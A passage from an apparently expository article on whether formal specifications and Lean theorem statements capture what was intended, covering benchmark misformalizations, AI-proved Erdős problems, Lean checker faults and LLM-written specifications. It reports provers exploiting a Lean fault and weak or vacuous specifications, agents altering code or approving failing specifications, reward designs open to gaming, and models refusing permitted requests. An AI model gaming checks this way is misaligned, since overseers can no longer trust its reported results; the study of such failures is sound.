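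A shared vocabulary can cause the same problem even among different models. One rule in AWS's documentation grants parental leave to full-time employees who have worked "for more than 12 months", which the formal version writes as `tenureMonths > 12`. The same page recommends defining `tenureMonths` as the number of complete months. An employee with 12 months and three weeks of service has worked for more than 12 months, but her `tenureMonths` is 12, so the formal rule doesn't grant her leave. Every model that uses this variable as defined would get the same result.

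The logic may be unable to express part of the requirement. Hall and Eiers use formulas about a single moment, so they can only approximate "the blood pump stops and remains stopped". Five formalizations can all match and still omit the condition that the pump remains stopped. Writing the requirement in two different formal languages would help here, if at least one of them can express change over time.

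Two careful readers will also share any omission in the source text, for example if the handbook's author forgot to mention adoptive parents.

### Rules that stay in prose

Some specifications have no formal version to compare, such as the documents, often called model specs, in which AI companies describe how their language models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for contradictions and unclear passages in OpenAI's document by generating requests that set one value against another. One request asks for a statement, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve a company's computing costs. A model can't both follow that instruction and give sound business advice.

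The study had four main steps:

1. Draw 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, and have language models write requests that force a choice between the two. Add versions in which the user clearly favours one side. This produced more than 410,000 requests.
2. Collect answers from 12 models made by four companies.
3. Score from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favours each value, and use the standard deviation across models as a measure of disagreement. A value of 1.5 or more means that at least two models differ by three points or more.
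4. Have three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models comply with OpenAI's document.

More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement. The judges found that all five OpenAI models failed to comply on 0.7% of the requests where the models disagreed least, compared with 9.7% of those where the models disagreed most. Disagreement is therefore a useful guide to which requests a person should read first.

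If a request for information could serve research or harm, refusing may violate the principle "assume best intentions", while answering may violate a safety rule. In another case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, and another rejected it because it left out established science. The request works like a distinguishing input, since it shows that the judges read the factual accuracy requirement differently.

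But the study can't prove that the document contradicts itself. Two principles contradict each other only if both are absolute, and a reader may treat "assume best intentions" as a default that safety rules override. There is no agreed formula that a solver could check. When all five models fail, the cause may be their training rather than the text. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' answers with judgements from other models, whose agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The 9.7% figure uses a majority vote of the judges, and it rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough.

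Agreement among models doesn't show that a passage is free of problems either. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, although the document tells them to present perspectives from across the range of opinion. Ranking requests by disagreement would have put this one near the bottom. The requests also under-represent serious biological and chemical risks, because the models that were supposed to write requests about them often refused.

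## Checking that a formal theorem says what was meant

In Lean, a theorem statement is literally a specification. The statement is a type, the proof is a program, and Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, accepts the proof if it has that type. A statement weaker than the intended theorem therefore leaves the same kind of gap as a weak postcondition.

A mathematician who works out a proof by hand often notices a faulty statement, because the proof is suspiciously easy or keeps failing. When an AI system writes the proof, possibly nobody has worked through it that way. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* puts Anthropic's formal proof of the theorem at 13 million lines of Lean. If Lean's kernel has accepted the proof, nobody has to read those lines, but somebody still has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

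How much reading that takes depends on the subject. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard described a harder case in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread started by Nguyễn (2025). The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve. At the time, Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, defined elliptic curves but neither quantity, so anyone stating the conjecture would have had to define both first. A mistake in either definition would change the theorem's meaning without changing how the statement looked.

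### Traps in the translation

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects translation faults from five sets of Lean problems that developers use to measure AI provers. Many of these faults come from conventions that a mathematician wouldn't expect.

One is Lean's rule, mentioned earlier, that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. A problem in the benchmark FormalMath defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The answer is that N contains all of M and something more. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, which changes N:

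| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 on paper | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on in both versions. On paper, N contains all of these and also 1. In Lean, N is missing both 1 and 2, so M contains N and the benchmark's theorem is false.

Division by zero also returns zero. Functions in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib supplies a default, which users call a junk value. For example, the equation 1/x = 0 has no solution on paper, but in Lean x = 0 solves it. A prover could never show that the equation has no solution, and could easily show that it has exactly one. Junk values can also combine with other errors. Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes a formal version of Erdős problem 480 in which a typo required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. Aristotle,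 an AI prover from the company Harmonic, found a counterexample that used both the typo and a junk value.

A formal statement can omit hypotheses that the informal problem leaves unstated. In one competition problem in CombiBench, the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version didn't require the points to be distinct. If all 997 lie in the same place, there is only one red point, so the statement was false. The early version also counted each point as the midpoint of itself, which would have made the claim easier to prove even with distinct points. The repaired version corrects both faults.

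It can be hard to judge whether a missing hypothesis matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear-algebra exercise whose Lean version omits a condition they call essential, that the vector space be finite-dimensional. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and has the same image under the map as the whole space. Any complement of the null space works, and every subspace has a complement given the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses. The Lean version is therefore true, and more general than the exercise.

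A translation can also drop half of the question. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns a triangle with sides a, b and c. It asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

and then asks when equality occurs. Several versions of the benchmark miniF2F contain only the inequality. A fuller version, from Harmonic, adds that the expression is zero exactly when a = b and b = c.

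A theorem with contradictory hypotheses proves nothing useful, just like a proof about a program whose precondition is contradictory. Another CombiBench problem concerns an endless word in two letters with minimal period N, meaning that shifting the word by N letters leaves it unchanged and no smaller shift does. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period. That included zero, and shifting a word by zero letters always leaves it unchanged, so no word could satisfy the hypothesis. A model therefore proved the theorem by deriving a contradiction, without any argument about words. Requiring the smaller shift to be above zero fixes the statement.

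### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that check Lean statements for such faults on a large scale. For each subtraction a − b of natural numbers, for instance, a program tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that b is no larger than a, and reports the subtraction only if the proof fails. Other checks look for unguarded divisions, square roots and logarithms. Three kinds of check can show that something is definitely wrong: a search for small counterexamples, an attempt to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, and a search for statements that a file assumes as axioms.

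They ran the checks on 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and published the results in June 2026.

| Benchmark | Versions checked | Findings | With a machine-checked certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 773 | 36 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 149 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 78 | 1 |
| All | 13 | 4,833 | 398 |

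These totals aren't error rates, because a problem can trigger several checks and the audit counts forks and subsets separately. Two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements under different groupings, so each of their 74 findings appears twice. Half of the 398 certificates are for the 199 axioms in ProverBench. An axiom is a serious fault in a benchmark, because a prover can cite it instead of proving anything, but it is a different fault from a mistranslation.

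Most findings without a certificate are warnings about arithmetic, and some are false alarms, because a guard can be in a definition that the program doesn't search. The researchers checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 genuine.

Programs of this kind can't tell whether a statement matches the informal problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on this task, giving them 92 problems with known labels and asking about six types of error in each, which made 552 judgements. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning caught nearly all the real errors (recall 0.91), but about three in four of its reports were wrong (precision 0.24). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly higher precision (0.30) and slightly lower recall (0.87).

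The scoring was strict, since a real error reported under the wrong type counted as a false alarm. The reports might therefore be more useful than 0.24 suggests to someone who only wants to know which statements to reread. But the researchers chose the problems from places where they already had labelled errors, and in a cleaner collection a larger share of the reports would probably be false. The models were much better at spotting missing conditions and wrong definitions than translations that had changed the logic.

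Faulty formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems whose certified faults had made them unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead. The provers scored lower on a human-corrected version of ProofNet than on the original, which contained easier theorems than intended. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so a believable overall score doesn't show that its statements are right.

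Some of the repairs are simple. Lean can treat an undeclared symbol as a new variable, so a statement with a mistyped name may pass unnoticed. Turning this feature off makes Lean report the error. But no setting helps if the informal problem itself is wrong. For example, one ProverBench problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy sets u = y − 2x and gives the solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, which swaps x and u.

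### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a library of open problems stated in Lean, includes many of these questions. In late November 2025, Alexeev ran Aristotle overnight on several that were still open, and by morning it had produced a proof of problem 124.

The problem starts with whole numbers 3 ≤ d₁ < d₂ < ... < dᵣ that satisfy

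1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + ... + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

Can every sufficiently large whole number be written as a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once? The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 3 and 6, and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. With these bases, 14 can be written as 7 + 4 + 3.

The answer depends on whether the zeroth power counts. If it does, every base contributes a 1, and a short argument settles the question:

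1. List all the powers of all the bases in ascending order, starting with the 1s.
2. Take any power x on the list. For a base d, let dᵐ be its first power that is at least x. The smaller powers of d add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Add this up over all the bases. By the condition above, the powers smaller than x total at least x − 1.
4. Each number on the list is therefore at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it. By a known result, Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is then a sum of entries from the list, each used at most once.

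Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now gives two formal statements. Aristotle proved the one that includes the zeroth power. The other allows only powers from some dᵏ upwards, with k at least 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor, since a set of even bases could produce only even numbers. The short argument fails for this second version because the list no longer starts with 1. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed this harder version in 1996, and Alexeev writes that it still appears to be open.

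Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a misformalization, but the Lean statement was faithful to its source. Bloom confirmed in Nguyễn's thread that Aristotle had correctly proved a question that Erdős, writing alone, asked in two collections published in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswrote it, though he also thought it possible that all four authors had overlooked the easy argument. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, attributed the problem to a key hypothesis that Erdős had omitted. A reviewer who compared the Lean statement with the 1997 text would have approved it, and could have found the difference only by also reading the 1996 paper.

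Alexeev has had similar surprises with other problems, including problem 56. Mathematicians had disproved it in 1994 with a counterexample in which one parameter is 212. When Alexeev tried to formalize the problem, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with parameters around 2, because the conjecture as written lacked a hypothesis that everyone had taken for granted. A prover is therefore useful for checking statements, and an unexpectedly short proof or disproof is a good reason to reread the question.

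### Valid answers to the wrong question

A larger trial suggests that problem 124 wasn't an isolated case. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own checks, which worked on ordinary prose rather than Lean, left 212 candidate solutions, which mathematicians then graded.

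| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid, and answers the intended question | 13 |
| Valid, but answers a question Erdős did not mean | 50 |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question is open-ended | 12 |

Of the 63 valid solutions, 50 (79%) did not answer the intended question. In most of these cases, the wording could legitimately be read in more than one way. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses, and it confused, for instance, two operations that mathematicians both call convolution. Other problems contained errors from the site's transcription or from Erdős's own papers.

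Outside experts had to sort out Problem 75. It asks for a graph, a network of points and links, with chromatic number ℵ₁, which means that the smallest uncountable number of colours is needed to colour the points so that no two linked points match. Each finite part of the graph must also contain a large group of points with no links between them. Bloom's site had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper, but in that paper Erdős had left out the condition that the graph have only ℵ₁ points. A DeepMind model answered a stronger version of the question with a graph that has far more than ℵ₁ points. After some repair, the proof was correct and not trivial, so nothing about it looked suspicious.

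In Asher's thread *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026), the mathematician Joseph Myers argued that formal proofs, such as those written in Lean, could help separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 valid ones, but would do much less to show which valid solutions were interesting. Kevin Barreto, who worked on the project, wrote that he had pushed for formalizing the solutions automatically, but his colleagues decided against it because of the effort needed to verify the formal statements.

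### Settling the statement before the proof

Epoch AI, a research group, did that work in advance for a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or studied. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*) took 50 of the 68 Lean statements from the Formal Conjectures library. Where the library offered several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. An automatic pipeline wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. Where Erdős's question was too vague to have a single formal version, Bloom picked the candidate closest to the spirit of the question, which was usually the hardest. One problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Since the answer is a number and the benchmark accepts only proofs and disproofs, the problem became three conjectures, for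 5, 6 and 7 colours.

Bloom runs the site the problems come from, so a better-placed reviewer would be hard to find, but he is one person. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a statement-by-statement review only for the 18 new translations. The accuracy of the other 50 depends on Bloom's selection and on the volunteers who wrote and corrected them.

An earlier project by another team shows why the choice of statement matters. Its agent worked through 353 formal Erdős statements and resolved nine, which belonged to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously solved. Problem 741 asks about the density of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. That share may not approach a single value as larger numbers are included, so mathematicians distinguish exact, upper and lower density. The agent disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved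 it for upper density, and the lower-density version is still open.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. One was problem 1, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers, none larger than N, whose subsets all have different sums. The powers of 2 from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property. Erdős conjectured that N can never be much smaller than 2ⁿ⁻¹, meaning that some constant c > 0 satisfies N ≥ c·2ⁿ for every such set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this in Lean.

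A reviewer has to check where the statement introduces the constant c. The conjecture is "there is a c that works for every set", but "for every set there is a c that works" is trivially true, and the two differ in Lean only by the order of two symbols. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the statement before the model began, and software confirmed that the model had disproved exactly that statement. Bloom then studied the argument, found a more natural way to describe it and wrote a detailed sketch in ordinary mathematical language. Studying the proof in this way also tests the statement, since someone who understands a proof can see what it establishes. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that mathematicians have not yet fully understood the result.

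OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can be compared with a problem statement that has been public since 2000. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI released a paper and a Lean version, and presented the result as statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize problem. The prover's developers therefore couldn't adjust the wording of the intended theorem. The official wording also shows a limitation of the result. Statement C allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's solution uses one, though a casual reader might assume there is no such force. Formalization and verification took GPT-6 Astra 17 hours. Quanta Magazine writes that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but the check covers only the proof. A person still has to compare the Lean theorem,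 including its definitions of smoothness and of a solution, with statement C.

### Faults in the checker

All of this assumes that Lean accepts only valid proofs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. They relied on a function that extracts part of a string. On certain extreme inputs, the function's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results. A proof that used both could derive a contradiction, which makes any statement provable.

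The fault was outside the kernel. The proof worked only with an option that lets Lean trust the result of compiled code instead of checking the computation in the kernel. Lean records this trust as an extra axiom, and the standard command for listing a theorem's axioms showed it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. The fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1.

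Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an older fault, which Lean's developers fixed in version 4.20.0. Under certain conditions, Lean could drop a theorem before it reached the kernel and still report no error. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this fault. The model presumably produced them without identifying a fault in Lean. Its training had rewarded whatever Lean appeared to accept, as with the provers that learned to exploit weak specifications.

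Independent rechecking catches faults of this sort because it doesn't rely on the first verdict. Epoch AI uses Comparator, which rebuilds an untrusted proof in isolation and compares its statement, and every definition the statement uses, with a trusted copy. Comparator also runs the whole proof through the kernel again and permits only Lean's three standard axioms. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would fail the axiom check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator doesn't address the dropped theorems. But if it works as Adamczewski and Bloom describe, it should also reject a theorem that never reached the kernel, because it would not find that theorem among the declarations the kernel had accepted.

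Comparator still relies on the kernel, its own code and the sandbox it runs in. Trail of Bits recommends more work on alternative kernels, which are separate programs that check the same proofs. A false proof would then have to exploit a fault in both kernels, which is much less likely if different people wrote them. But both kernels would accept the proof of the CombiBench theorem with contradictory hypotheses, because that proof is valid.

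## Specifications written by language models

Language models can produce more specifications than experts can read, so researchers usually judge them with automatic measures. Four such measures are common, and a bad specification can score well on any of them.

| Measure | What success establishes | How a bad specification can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | The verifier can read it | It may have the wrong content |
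| The reference program verifies against it | It allows everything the program does | It may also allow everything else |
| It rejects wrong programs or outputs | It excludes those particular mistakes | It may allow other mistakes, or reject correct outputs too |
| It is provably equivalent to a trusted specification | Both allow the same behaviour | The trusted specification may be wrong |

A good specification can also score poorly. The second and fourth measures require a proof, as do many versions of the third, so a low score may only mean that the prover was weak.

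### A verified specification with two faults

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, discuss a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this specification for it:

- **Precondition:** the input lies between "A" and "z" in the standard order of characters.
- **Postcondition:** if the input is a lowercase letter, the result is an uppercase letter.

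The method passes verification, but the postcondition is too weak. It allows "a" to become "Q", and it doesn't restrict the result for any other kind of input, so a method that always returns "Q" would also pass. The precondition is too strong, because it excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly.

FormalBench, a benchmark for generated specifications, scores each one by the share of mutant programs that fail verification against it. Misu and colleagues calculated this score for several specifications of a method, using 33 mutants of that method.

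| Specification | Mutant score |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.09 |
| The model's | 0.36 |
| The model's, without its precondition | 0.39 |
| Exact | 0.94 |

The ranking is sensible, but a score of 0.36 doesn't show which condition to change or whether to strengthen or weaken it. Removing the precondition corrects one of the two faults, but only one more mutant fails verification. This is because the postcondition doesn't restrict the result for "+", so a mutant that mishandles "+" passes whether or not the precondition allows "+". The one additional mutant failed only because the verifier couldn't prove a range check in the altered code. Unproved range checks also account for the empty specification's score of 0.09. The score doesn't show when the specification is finished either, because two mutants behave exactly like the original and so no specification can reach 1.

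Spec-Harness replaces the single number with four, which are the soundness and completeness scores described earlier, calculated separately for the precondition and the postcondition:

1. Run the reference method on a set of inputs and record the outputs, along with any inputs that make it fail.
2. Replace the method's code with a stub that fixes one input and one output.
3. Ask the verifier to prove that the specification accepts this case and, separately, that it rejects it. Count only successful proofs.
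4. Repeat with altered outputs and with the inputs that made the method fail.

For the letter-case method, a postcondition that accepts "Q" as the result for "a" gets a lower completeness score, which shows that it should be tightened to reject wrong outputs. A precondition that excludes "+" gets a lower soundness score, which shows that it should be loosened to allow valid inputs.

Misu and colleagues tested 14,936 verified specifications, nearly all written by six language models and the rest by two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had changed the code. Only 35.6% had a postcondition that accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

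A high verification rate can be misleading. Houdini, one of the older tools, verified 94% of the 120 methods in one benchmark, compared with 68% for the best combination of model and prompt. But its specifications passed the stricter test on outputs for only 2% of the methods, compared with 44% for the leading configuration of the prompting method SpecGen. Houdini starts with many candidate conditions and removes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions remain and make the proofs vacuous.

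The mutant score is still useful for ranking specifications. Across 55 specifications with both a mutant score and human ratings, the score had a correlation of 0.72 with the completeness ratings, compared with 0.45 for Spec-Harness. However, only 27% of the failures it counted came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. The others were timeouts or unrelated proof failures, which give a model little guidance on what to repair.

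The four scores did help coding agents. Misu and colleagues offered the scores to the agents as feedback, then evaluated the final specifications on tests the agents had not seen. Across the same 120 methods, the share with a verified specification that passed the stricter test rose from 60% to 75% for Codex and from 52% to 62% for Claude Code. But the share with any verified specification fell from 86% to 74% for Claude Code, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove and each agent had only ten tool calls.

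### Specifications for faulty programs

Spec-Harness treats the reference method's outputs as correct, so if the method has a bug, a specification that matches the buggy behavior exactly gets a perfect score.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs written by human competitors, each with the description of the problem it was meant to solve. The prompt did not mention that the code was faulty. A specification that matches the description should make verification fail, but failure alone does not show that the specification matches. For example, suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but returns the first.

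| Specification | Does the faulty program verify? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in the list, and no element is larger | No | Consistent with the requirement |
| The result is the smallest element | No | Wrong |
| The result is in the list | Yes | Weak |
| The result is the first element | Yes | Misled by the code |

Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications by running each program on up to 40 contest tests and checking the specification during each run.

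| Model | Consistent | Wrong | Misled | Weak | Unclassified | Did not parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 103 | 48 | 35 | 82 | 413 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 156 | 27 | 6 | 303 | 176 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 219 | 109 | 36 | 33 | 116 | 390 |

Each model wrote a consistent specification for about a quarter of the programs. GPT-5.5's true share may be higher, because many of its specifications were too complex for the run-time checks. In 111 of the 185 specifications that accepted faulty code, the code had misled the model, and the other 74 were merely weak.

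The run-time checks separate these last two groups only roughly, because a specification that copies the bug accepts the faulty runs just as a weak one does. People also classified a sample of 150 specifications by hand and put 48 in the misled group and 27 in the weak group, which supports the same conclusion. The difference matters for an audit because adding the missing conditions repairs a weak specification, but somebody has to spot the wrong condition in a misled one.

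Of GPT-5.5's specifications that parsed, 95% made the faulty program fail verification. But when the model received the same kind of input with correct programs, 67% of its parsed specifications failed verification too. A failed proof is therefore poor evidence that a specification has exposed a bug.

On 500 correct programs, 22.7% of the three models' specifications verified when the model saw only the code, and 18.5% when it also saw the description. In one task, the program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 to count the cells in a growing diamond. GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition when it saw only the code, and the proof was immediate. When it also saw the description, which says the diamond grows one layer at a time, it wrote a recursive definition that the solver could not prove equivalent to the formula. The second specification is arguably better because it comes from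 the requirement, but it counts as a failure in the verification rate.

### Hidden tests and weak provers

The hidden contest tests in *Verus-SpecGym* don't depend on how the model reads the task. Its 581 tasks have an average of about 230 tests each. Agents had 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 per task.

| Model | Passes all tests of what to accept | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
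| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the scores don't measure what the newest ones can do. The tests of what a specification should reject changed GPT-5.3-Codex's score the most. Without them, it was close behind Gemini. Many specifications by the three lowest-scoring models did not compile.

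*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea using the proof assistant Rocq. Six models wrote specifications for 164 short tasks, working from the tasks' descriptions and correct programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that each specification accepts every correct output in a large test suite. The table shows how many specifications remained after each stage for four of the models.

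| Model that wrote the specification | Parses | Accepts the first correct output | Accepts all correct outputs | No proof that it accepts a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 74 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 | 7 |

Gemini's score of 46 out of 164 is close to the human score. Experts wrote and cross-checked a specification for every task, but the prover could confirm all the correct outputs for only 50. Most of the drop between the second and third stages is therefore probably due to the difficulty of the proofs, which averaged more than 700 per task.

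The last stage removed nothing for any model. Yang and colleagues infer that a specification that passes all the correct cases is usually precise enough to reject wrong ones. But their test is lenient, because a wrong output counts against a specification only if a model first flags it as one the specification may accept and then proves that it does. *Verus-SpecGym* runs the specification when a proof attempt is inconclusive, so it can find gaps that no model has flagged. Its tasks are also harder, which may explain part of the difference.

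### Equivalence to a trusted specification

CLEVER, the Lean benchmark mentioned earlier, uses the strictest of the four measures. A model writes a specification for each of 161 problems and must then prove it equivalent to a human-written reference. In the original evaluation, the best system succeeded on three.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with newer coding agents. The table gives the results of the runs where agents received writing guidelines, examples and test cases.

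| Agent | Judged valid, of 161 | Proved equivalent, of 161 | Proved equivalent, of the 80 with sound references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 157 | 56 | 56 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 140 | 56 | 55 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 123 | 42 | 41 |

The main obstacle was the reference specifications. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of them, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. A correct specification can't be equivalent to a wrong reference, so nearly all the successful proofs are for problems with sound references. Another 13 problem descriptions could reasonably be read in two ways. Claude wrote up to four candidate specifications for each of 105 unresolved problems. Only 15 of the 290 candidates matched the reference, resolving 11 problems.

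The rise from three problems to 56 reflects changes in the test conditions as well as better models. The original evaluation allowed ten minutes per problem, and the newer agents had search tools and more guidance. The "judged valid" column also needs caution because it records the agents' own verdicts, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's for evident errors. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 specifications that it had written and that failed hidden tests.

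If no program can satisfy either of two specifications, they are vacuously equivalent because both allow no behaviour. A proof of their equivalence then succeeds even though both are useless.

### Rewarding specifications that reject wrong outputs

If a verifier provides the reward in training, a model can earn it with an empty specification. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, add a reward for rejecting wrong outputs. Their system runs a Dafny program, records its outputs and has a language model propose plausible wrong ones. It then scores each specification as follows:

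reward = 0.05 (contains Dafny code) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × share of wrong outputs rejected

A specification that fails one stage earns nothing for later stages.

Their example is a program that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Suppose the wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array. If a specification requires only that the result for a non-empty array be at least as large as every element, it rejects only the 3, and its reward is 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4 = 0.625. Requiring that result to also be an element of the array rejects 14 and 100, which raises the reward to 0.875. The last 0.125 requires a condition for the empty array.

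Without further safeguards, a specification that is always true would still get a reward of 0.50 because it verifies. Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward for recognizably empty specifications, changed code or added assumptions.

The models were trained on one collection of programs and tested on 232 programs from another. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised the share of programs with a verified specification after eight attempts from 11.2% to 16.8%, so most programs still had none. It also raised the average share of wrong outputs rejected from 21.4% to 27.0%.

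The rejection score also counts specifications that don't verify. With a single attempt, the trained model's specifications rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs on average, although only 10.4% of the specifications verified, so more than half of that score must come from specifications that the program was not proven to satisfy. In an experiment with a smaller model, removing the reward for verification raised the single-attempt rejection score from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. A specification that rejects every output would score 100%, so the rewards for rejection and verification are useful only together.

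Huang and colleagues compared SpecRL with a reward for proving that the new specification is at least as strong as a reference. In one example, a program searches a list for a name and returns true if it finds it. The reference specification restricted only the result "true", so it rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained against references added a condition for the first position in the list, and its specification rejected five. That specification was already stronger than the reference, so the model could earn no more reward by improving it. SpecRL's model wrote "true exactly when the name is in the list", which rejected all eight.

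Like Spec-Harness, SpecRL counts an output as wrong if it differs from what the program returned. If the search function skipped the last name in the list, SpecRL would reward a specification that skipped it too.

### One model for the specification, program and tests

An agent that builds software from a short request may write the specification, the program and the tests itself. If it misreads the request, all three can contain the same mistake. Several formalizations written by one model can also share a misreading.

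The studies above give only indirect evidence about this risk, and they don't suggest that the mistakes always coincide. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification for 187 tasks that have a single right answer per input and that it also tried to solve in Python. Its program was correct for 153 of them. It had evidently understood most of these tasks, so its program and specification often differed. Trying to prove that the program meets the specification might expose the difference, but only if the specification is too strong.

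If a proof fails, the agent has to decide whether to change the program or the specification. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, repeated attempts at repair raised the share of specifications that verified on correct code from 18.5% to 24.3%. On faulty code, repair increased the number of consistent specifications from the two cheaper models but slightly reduced the number from GPT-5.5, from 256 to 251. GPT-5.5's share of consistent specifications peaked after the first round and then fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that continued repair can move a specification towards the faulty code.

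Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, remove this choice by fixing the specifications in advance. Their benchmark has 43 Lean projects with 2,705 human-checked specifications, and agents write the programs and proofs. The grader copies only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a clean project and rejects proofs that rely on new axioms. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects. Some agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. This is legitimate as long as the specifications cover everything the user needs, such as speed.

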